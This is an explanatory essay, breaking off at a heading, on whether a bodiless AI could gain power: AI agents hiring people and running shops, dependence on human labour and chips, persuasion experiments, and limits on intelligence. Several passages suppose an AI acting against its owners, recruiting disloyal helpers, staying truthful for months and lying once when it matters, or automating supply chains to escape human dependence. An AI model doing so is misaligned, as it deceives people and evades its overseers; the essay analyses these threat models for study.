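In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. A requester posts a task and a price, people apply, and the worker sends proof such as a photograph. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that requesters can pay through cryptocurrency wallets, the payment company Stripe or credit on the site, and that humans post tasks there too.

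Humans seem to post most of the tasks on the site where AI agents can hire people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Software posted 99 of them through connections meant for programs, and the other 204 came through the ordinary website. A person could have been directing the software in any of the 99 cases, and an AI agent could have used the website, so these numbers don't show how many tasks came from an AI acting alone. Workers couldn't tell either, because the site described 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that had used a connection meant for programs.

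A count from 31 May gives a similar picture. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Three-quarters of the agent-or-bot tasks required physical action, compared with 45% of the human ones, as one would expect if AI agents mostly hire people for things they can't do themselves. But the 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names, and nobody had verified the labels.

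There is also little evidence that much work gets done. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 tasks marked as completed, but 35 of them had no record of a worker filling the position. By the time of YeckehZaare's count, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site and earned nothing. Many people are willing to do the work, though. The 303 tasks in February had attracted nearly 51,000 applications, at a median price of $25 per worker.

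Andon Labs has gone further by giving AI agents real businesses to run. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes its San Francisco shop, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. It also posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to an Andon Labs statement quoted by Blooloop.

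Luna was much better at hiring staff than at managing them. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, one employee said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Another worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its records and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. A September headline in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

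The agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more impressed. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Petersson's claims that these businesses have no human decision-makers and that people couldn't do much better than AI at running a vending machine. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the dismissal at Andon Market. But Petersson also says that the agents do best when the business is simple and get overwhelmed when a hundred requests arrive together. Better models may not have these weaknesses,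 since Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest.

### Refusals, reports and paper trails

In each of these AI cases, people supplied the accounts and the starting money. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or developer who connected them. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay. An AI system acting against its owner's wishes would have to do without this support or find someone else to provide it.

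A system without a body would also have to rely on people, who can refuse, make mistakes or call the police. If a plan needed 100 people, and each had an independent 2% chance of getting suspicious and reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With ten people, it would be 82%. A large conspiracy is therefore fragile even if nearly everyone in it is loyal or incurious.

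But most people can report only what they notice. Someone who photographs a shop front for $25 doesn't learn why the requester wants the picture, and a hundred such people might all keep quiet because none of them sees anything wrong. Allies with their own reasons to help are also less likely to report the system. An unusually persuasive system would have an easier time with both groups.

Identity checks and payment records are a more dependable obstacle. A bank or payment company can freeze an account and tell investigators who opened it. Cryptocurrency wallets don't need a name, but Bitcoin's record of payments is public, so people would notice if Nakamoto's coins moved. Such records help only if somebody looks at them in time. On RentAHuman, YeckehZaare found that 31% of the tasks asked for proof of the worker's identity, but the labels describing the requesters were unverified. Requiring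 the same proof from anyone who pays for work would help, although a human ally could still pass the check on an AI system's behalf.

### Power stations and chip factories

A more basic objection is that AI systems run on hardware that people make and maintain. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. A system that wiped out or crippled humanity tomorrow would soon stop working.

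*Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that the hard part for a hostile AI would be automating the economy, since it wouldn't want to take over one that depended on the labour of people who were now dead. A commenter on the post replies that the AI would need to automate only the parts it used, such as mining, transport and computer manufacturing, and could ignore food, films and medicine. That would still be an enormous job. A chip factory with 95% of its work automated would need people for the other 5%, and they could stop production.

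How long this would last depends on how fast robots spread and how much they can do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before. A hundredfold increase would take over fifty years at that rate, or less than seven if the number doubled every year. Most of these machines are arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place, so even a hundredfold increase wouldn't produce a robot that could repair a power station. AI that was good at controlling more flexible robots could change this quickly, but somebody would still have to build the robots.

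As long as an AI needs human labour, that need protects people from extermination better than from losing control. Dictators depend on farmers and electricians, most of whom keep working because they have families to feed. The staff of a power station would likewise have good reasons to keep it running, even if an AI was using the electricity. They would have leverage if they knew what was happening and acted together.

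People might also help end this dependence without meaning to. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which people approve most of the automation themselves, because the robots are profitable and no country wants to fall behind its rivals.

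## How well can AI systems persuade people?

An AI system without a body usually needs people to agree to act for it, such as a worker accepting a job or an official following advice. If it could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything, its lack of a body would hardly matter.

### The AI-box games

People believe this partly because of two games that Yudkowsky played in 2002. Others had told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers sealed it inside a computer and spoke to it only through a text window. He thought it would persuade someone to release it, and offered to play the AI against anyone who was sure they could resist. In each game, he and a volunteer typed to each other for at least two hours. The volunteers could refuse to let him out for any reason or none, and would win a little money by refusing, but both let him out.

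These games are weak evidence. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, so nobody can check what changed the volunteers' minds, and the volunteers knew that giving in would do no real harm. He also played only five games, winning the first two and then one of three played for higher stakes. Three wins in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Experiments with thousands of people are much more informative.

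### Conspiracy theories, debates and a quiz

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment on people who believe conspiracy theories, a group supposed to be nearly impossible to persuade. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it. A comparison group chatted with GPT-4 about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello and others have since found that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

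That experiment didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They gave 900 people a side to argue on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents without it, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale (equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100). Without the information, GPT-4 wasn't reliably better than a human. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it. The researchers asked for opinions only right after the debate, so they couldn't tell how long the effect lasted.

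The study doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although it became known as evidence that AI is dangerous when it knows who you are. In a September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in the study. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data is not statistically significant.

Participants in such debates have little reason to care about winning. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, which was correct about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade other quiz takers in the same way. Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for 68% of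 the time and the answer a human argued for 60% of the time.

People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. They got 78% when a human argued for the right answer and 82% when Claude did. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 was compared with the human persuaders from the first experiment and beat them only when arguing for wrong answers.

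*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including the debates and the quiz, with 17,422 participants in total. It found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 of a standard deviation), although results varied a lot from study to study. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of them tested GPT-3 or had people read a single message instead of holding a conversation, so the result is a fair summary of how older models did but is out of date.

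### AI against champion debaters

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than that chat did.

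| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | How far AI was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, moved people by about 13 or 14 points. The human debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The highest individual estimate among the 275 people in the first four rows was 9.9 points.

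The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It had normally written 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

So the AI seems to have won through speed and volume. If it had found some deep insight into human psychology, it would presumably have kept part of its lead when its messages were short. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, which may be why it did no better than humans when it lacked personal data. Matching coached champions is still impressive, and an AI trying to persuade someone would have no reason to slow down. The rules exaggerated the gap somewhat, because the humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

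Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### How many people change sides?

The share of people who change their minds after a 13-point shift depends on where they started, and is not necessarily 13%. Suppose opinions on a policy are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone moves up by 13 points. People who started between 37 and 50 cross the midpoint. They make up 13% of the whole group, or 26% of those who were opposed.

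Opponents tend to move further than supporters, who have less room to move. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. Some people near the middle would have switched sides just by answering twice, so the gap between the AI and the humans is more informative than the percentages alone.

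Elections are different because many voters already strongly support or oppose a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that gain remained a month later. The pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement.

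An average shift of 3 points could mean that every voter moved by 3 points. Hardly anyone would then vote differently, since a committed Trump supporter who moves from 95 to 92 is still a Trump supporter. It could also mean that one voter in twenty moved by 60 points and the rest didn't move. The actual result seems to fall somewhere between these cases. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 21 people who hadn't planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and one in 35 switched to Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten switched.

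Among all participants, including those who already supported Harris, Lin and colleagues found that the share intending to vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation. At that rate, a campaign that needed 5,000 more votes would have to hold about 235,000 conversations, and soon before the election, because the effect fades. A chatbot could easily hold that many, but the campaign would have more trouble finding 235,000 people willing to discuss policy with a chatbot, since the participants in these experiments were paid.

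### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger project, compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. As in the later experiments, the researchers measured opinions before and after a conversation and compared them with those of a control group. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The researchers varied the models and instructions at random, so they could estimate how much each added to the persuasive effect.

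| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 | Not compared |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 | Improved when later training was the same |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by about 13 points |
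| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% |
| Selecting the reply predicted to be most persuasive | 2.3 for open-weight models, 0.6 for commercial ones | Accurate claims fell by 2 points for open-weight models |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 | Not compared |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a huge amount of text. Post-training can thus matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, which would add about 3.2 points.

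The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A model that size can run on a good laptop, so a developer's safeguards on its biggest models wouldn't stop someone from building a persuasive one. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations barely helped.

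Personalisation has done little in these experiments, though it is the method people worry about most. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to a person's characteristics. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Perhaps the best argument for a housing policy is the same for nearly everyone. The models in these studies had only about as much information on each person as a questionnaire collects. A system with access to years of someone's private messages might do better, but these studies didn't test that.

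### More claims, less truth

The methods that worked best all made the model state more facts, or at least more things that sounded like facts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In the later contest with human experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

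This is a correlation, and a persuader who makes many claims may also be better in other ways. The Canadian election experiment gives some causal evidence. The share of people intending to vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points when the chatbot supporting him could use facts and evidence, and by 2.5 points when it had to avoid them. The difference was not significant for the chatbot supporting his opponent, Mark Carney, so facts may not always matter this much.

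Inaccurate claims can still persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in their 2025 experiments as accurate, but accuracy dropped as models became more persuasive. They estimated that a system combining all the best methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

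Lying doesn't seem to make such a system more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. A model that has to produce 25 facts about rail fares probably makes false claims because it runs out of good facts. People rarely noticed the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the other person felt lied to.

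### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. Signing took slightly more effort than changing a survey answer, because people had to enter their name and email address on another website. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were more likely to sign than those who had discussed a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also donated about eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

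The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Telling the model to pack in facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. A mixture of methods, such as appealing to emotions and planning the next step, worked best. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, but got signatures mainly from people who already agreed. This suggests that an AI system looking for helpers would do better to find sympathisers, much as Cortés did, than to convert opponents.

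AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

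Signing a petition and giving away pennies require little of people, and the chatbots had less success with the one task that took some effort. People could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind their petition, and the chatbots got them to click only about two more times on average. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. None of these experiments involved asking anyone to risk a job, break a law or betray an employer, and an ethics committee would probably not allow it.

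In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though nobody had trained it to convince him. He published conversations with it and invited a lawyer to represent it, and Google dismissed him. His case shows that a chatbot can persuade someone, but he was one of well over 100,000 Google employees, and one case doesn't establish how often a system that was trying to persuade people would succeed.

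A system that needed only one helper could talk to many people. If one person in 10,000 would do something seriously disloyal for it, it would find about ten of them in 100,000 conversations. The other 99,990 or so could report the strange request, unless the system could tell from harmless small talk whom to ask. None of the experiments tested this kind of selection, because the researchers chose whom each persuader talked to and what they talked about.

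### Months of contact

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations shorter than 15 minutes, but longer contact seems to matter. Lemoine talked to LaMDA for months. Online fraudsters who pretend to be in love with their victims often message them for weeks or months before asking for money, and American victims report losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Suppose one conversation shifts an opinion by 10 points and 40% of the shift remains a month later, which is about what the 2025 experiments found. If the effects simply add up, monthly conversations would eventually produce a shift of

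10 + (10 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.4²) + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 80% would remain after a week, and weekly conversations would eventually produce an effect of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. That is not a realistic estimate, because later conversations would probably repeat earlier ones, but it shows that talking to the system regularly could matter much more than talking to it once. The effect could also be stronger if people became friends with the system. Some users were attached enough to a model to protest when its developer withdrew it.

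People can also lose trust in an AI persuader. In the quiz, Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders on the first question, but lost about one point of compliance with each further question. People seem to have caught it lying. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker stayed confident in the right one, the share of Claude's answers they accepted afterwards fell from 73% to 61%. For human persuaders, the share barely fell in the same situation. However, Claude's instructions made it argue for a wrong answer about half the time, and a more patient system could be truthful for months and lie only once, when it mattered.

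### When the other side has AI too

In most of these experiments, no one argues against the persuader. A real campaign, or a real AI system trying to gain influence, would have opponents who could use the same tools. In the US election experiment, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots had effects of similar size, so these effects might have mostly cancelled out if both chatbots had reached the same voters.

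In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story, and human judges who couldn't read the whole story chose between them. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The researchers could make the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by having them write several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters also made it easier for judges to find the truth, presumably because a persuasive debater is good at exposing the other one's mistakes. But each question had a correct answer, and the debaters could quote the story to prove their points, conditions that rarely hold in arguments about whom to trust with a company's money.

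Warnings can also make AI less persuasive, but people apparently care more about whose side a persuader is on than whether it is human. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that telling people an AI had written a message did not change how persuasive it was. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which warning people that a chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

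This kind of protection depends on the second system being independent of the first. If the chatbot trying to persuade you and the assistant you ask for a second opinion are copies of the same model, they may share a goal or a blind spot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the most persuasive AI, its developers could still bias the result by deciding which positions it will argue for.

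### Is there a ceiling?

If persuasion kept improving as models did, we could infer little about a superintelligence from the short-lived effects in today's experiments. So far, the improvement appears slow. Persuasion rises by 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, so gaining another 10 points through size alone would take about two million times as much. Better post-training could raise it much faster. But the newer models that competed against debaters in 2025 and 2026 achieved 13 or 14 points, somewhat less than the 15.9 points that Hackenburg's team had already estimated for the best combination of older methods. The issues and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of rapid improvement.

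Reading speed may be one limit on how persuasive AI can become. In the contest with experts, the AI wrote 6 or 7 messages of about 294 words each, or roughly 1,900 words in total. An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need about eight minutes to read them, and the conversation lasted about 14. If the AI won by making more claims, it can't make many more before the other person runs out of time or patience. To improve much further, it would have to choose better claims or use some method that doesn't depend on writing more.

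Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. The results for human persuaders fit this idea fairly well. The researchers estimated only small differences in ability within each group, and even world champions with weeks to prepare were only a few points better than ordinary online workers. Perhaps nobody, however clever, can change a stranger's opinion of rail policy much more than that in 15 minutes.

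Human persuaders who get extraordinary results usually pick people who already want something and wait until those people are frightened or short of money. They often offer more than arguments, and an AI system with a bank account could offer someone a salary. An experiment that assigns the persuader a random stranger and a fixed topic can't measure the upper limit of this kind of persuasion, because it removes most of the choices that a cleverer persuader would make better.

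## Does each further gain in intelligence bring less power?

Planning, inventing and forecasting may, like persuasion, have ceilings. If they do, a system could be far more intelligent than any human but only slightly more powerful. Many people who doubt that a superintelligence could take control think that intelligence has what economists call diminishing returns, so that each gain adds less power than the one before, just as a tenth bag of fertiliser adds far less to a harvest than the first.

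### Problems that are too easy or too hard

The political writer Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, asks how a paperclip-maximising AI would get from a computer in Silicon Valley to defeating the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that extra intelligence can be useless because a problem is either too easy or too hard. Once you understand what 5 × 5 means, for example, being cleverer doesn't help you understand it better. As for hard problems, Hanania suspects that someone with an IQ of 160 would have no better ideas about bringing democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 120, and he is sure that nobody could make Xi Jinping resign and dream of playing American football for Kansas City. He thinks most problems are too easy or too hard in this way, and that we overlook this because we care so much about the few things, such as getting a degree, that some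 people can do and others can't.

Hanania also points out that computers got good at chess by playing enormous numbers of practice games, which works because a simulated game is the same as a real one. Nobody has a simulator of Chinese politics, and you would have to try things out on China to learn whether one was accurate. Working up to conquest in small steps might not help either, since each step would be harder than the last and would give people and rival AI systems more time to respond. A sensible AI built to maximise paperclips might therefore make its company more efficient instead of trying to take over the world.

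Hanania called himself a complete novice and asked readers to point out his mistakes. Several replied that a machine could get people out of its way without understanding them, because destroying a society takes much less knowledge than running one. In a follow-up, Hanania accepted this and gave up the part of his argument that relied on the complexity of societies. It was a reasonable concession about extinction. But an AI system that still needed people to run its power stations couldn't kill them without losing its electricity, so his doubts about control mostly still hold.

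In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued more generally that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and the cleverest person of the Stone Age had no physics to learn. On this view, people are usually limited more by their circumstances than by their intelligence, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little. The argument applies better to Wills at Cooper's Creek than to an AI system trained on much of what people have written. Clever agents can also change their surroundings, as ambitious people do when they move to a city.

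Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired and an influence on Hanania, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how to stop ageing just by reading and reflecting on all the existing papers, because they don't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments on cells, animals and people, and wait for the results.

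*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) treats this as an open question about "headroom", the room for improvement above human level, which Grace expects to vary from task to task. There is none in noughts and crosses, and little in the design of forks, which are already about 95% as good as they can be. There may be a lot in tasks where people use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. She guesses that there is plenty overall, but doubts that one system somewhat cleverer than a person could match what whole societies do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about a hundred thousand people several years with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it.

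### Chaos

In some cases we can calculate the ceiling. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, introduce a series of articles for AI Impacts on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)

If a superintelligence designed instruments a thousand times more accurate than ours, its forecasts would start with a thousandth of our error. Since 2^10 is 1,024, that error would take about ten doublings, or twenty days, to grow to the size of our starting error. The thousandfold improvement in measurement would therefore add twenty days of useful forecasts, and adding another twenty would require another thousandfold improvement.

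Two days is a realistic figure. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors in AI weather models double every 1.5 to 2.3 days. But the calculation is too generous to the superintelligence, because it assumes that small errors grow no faster than large ones. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors about a whole storm system double in about three days, while errors about single clouds double faster, and errors about the eddies inside them faster still. Suppose a model can forecast seven days ahead, and each halving of the scale it can resolve adds only half as many days as the previous halving did. Then even infinitely many halvings give

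7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Nobody has proved that the equations for moving air behave this way. Some recent evidence also counts against a two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, until the forecasts fitted the actual weather. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days. But they had to know the weather in advance to find the adjustments, and the same adjustments cut the errors of a second AI model by only 21% at best. Palmer describes a test in which that second model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so models of this type may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

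Chaos may also affect predictions about people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that uncertainty about the activity of nerve cells typically grows so fast that an exact simulation of somebody's brain could go wrong within a second. A machine therefore probably couldn't plan a conversation by trying out every sentence on a simulated copy of you. It could still use rules of thumb, as human salespeople do, and these can be very good. An insurance company makes money by predicting roughly how many drivers will crash next year, even though it can't tell which ones.

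The same page discusses an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that a chief executive with AI advisers might do as well as an AI chief executive. AI Impacts sees some merit in the argument but doubts the conclusion, because intelligence still gives some advantage under chaos and people are bad at many things that aren't chaotic. The Swedish pattern would also appear if chief executives needed charm as well as intelligence, since employers would then accept slightly less intelligence to get more charm.

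### Waiting for results

In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. A machine that did the design work a thousand times faster would have cut those two days to three minutes without shortening the other eleven months.

Most of those months were spent on testing and manufacturing. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, for instance, gave about 43,000 volunteers either their vaccine or a dummy injection, and then had to wait for some of them to catch the disease. They counted 170 cases, 162 of them among people who had received the dummy. Those cases would have come sooner with a bigger trial or a worse outbreak, but not if the researchers had thought harder.

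The psychologist Steven Pinker generalises this point in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hanania quotes Pinker's argument and considers it a better version of his own. Pinker says that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold, because data from telescopes, laboratories and clinical trials arrive "at a rate set by the world". He also says that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so raw speed helps little in searching through them. The arithmetic is the same as for the weather. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets a system search theories only ten bits longer.

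But intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, even where it can't make each one faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a company needs about ten attempts for each success. If an AI system could pick drugs with a one-in-two chance of success, the company would need about two. Each trial would take as long as before, but the company could develop five times as many drugs with the same money and patients. Pinker himself says that progress depends on looking in the right part of the space of theories, and a more intelligent searcher would presumably do that better.

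Some delays are also chosen. Regulators demand long trials because they want medicines to be safe, and a system that didn't care about safety could skip them. It would still have to find out whether its inventions worked. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an AI Impacts article, thinks that even designing a dangerous virus would take a lot of laboratory work. Others in the same discussion are less confident, and relying on the need for laboratory work to protect us would be unwise.

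### Secrets, reactions and elections

A general's sealed orders can't be deduced from the newspapers. To learn them, a machine would need a spy or a break-in, and even that wouldn't help if the general hadn't yet made up his mind. People also react to what a clever opponent does. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now, and people getting much better at resisting advertisements as the advertisements improve.

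Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable version of this claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They think there is little room for improvement because so much of the uncertainty cannot be reduced.

Researchers usually measure such forecasts with the Brier score. They take the probability a forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best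 model 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute used a straight-line trend to project that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year or so.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that AI will pull clearly ahead, so a tie wouldn't refute them. How far anyone could beat the superforecasters depends on how much of the superforecasters' remaining error is due to chance. If every event had a true probability of 5%, a forecaster who knew this would still average 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, which would leave some room for improvement on 0.081 but not a great deal. The prediction will look wrong if models keep improving at the same pace well past the superforecasters, and right if they level off at about the same score. ForecastBench also includes many questions about things like share prices, so a clear lead on the benchmark wouldn't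 necessarily mean a lead in predicting elections.

A small lead can still be worth a lot to somebody who can use it repeatedly. A trader who wins 52% of even-money bets has a 48% chance of losing any one of them. Over 10,000 independent bets of £1 each, the trader's expected profit is £400, and the chance of ending up behind is only about 1 in 30,000. A slightly better forecaster could get rich this way. A coup is more like the single bet, because a plotter who fails usually can't keep trying.

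### Starting without a rook

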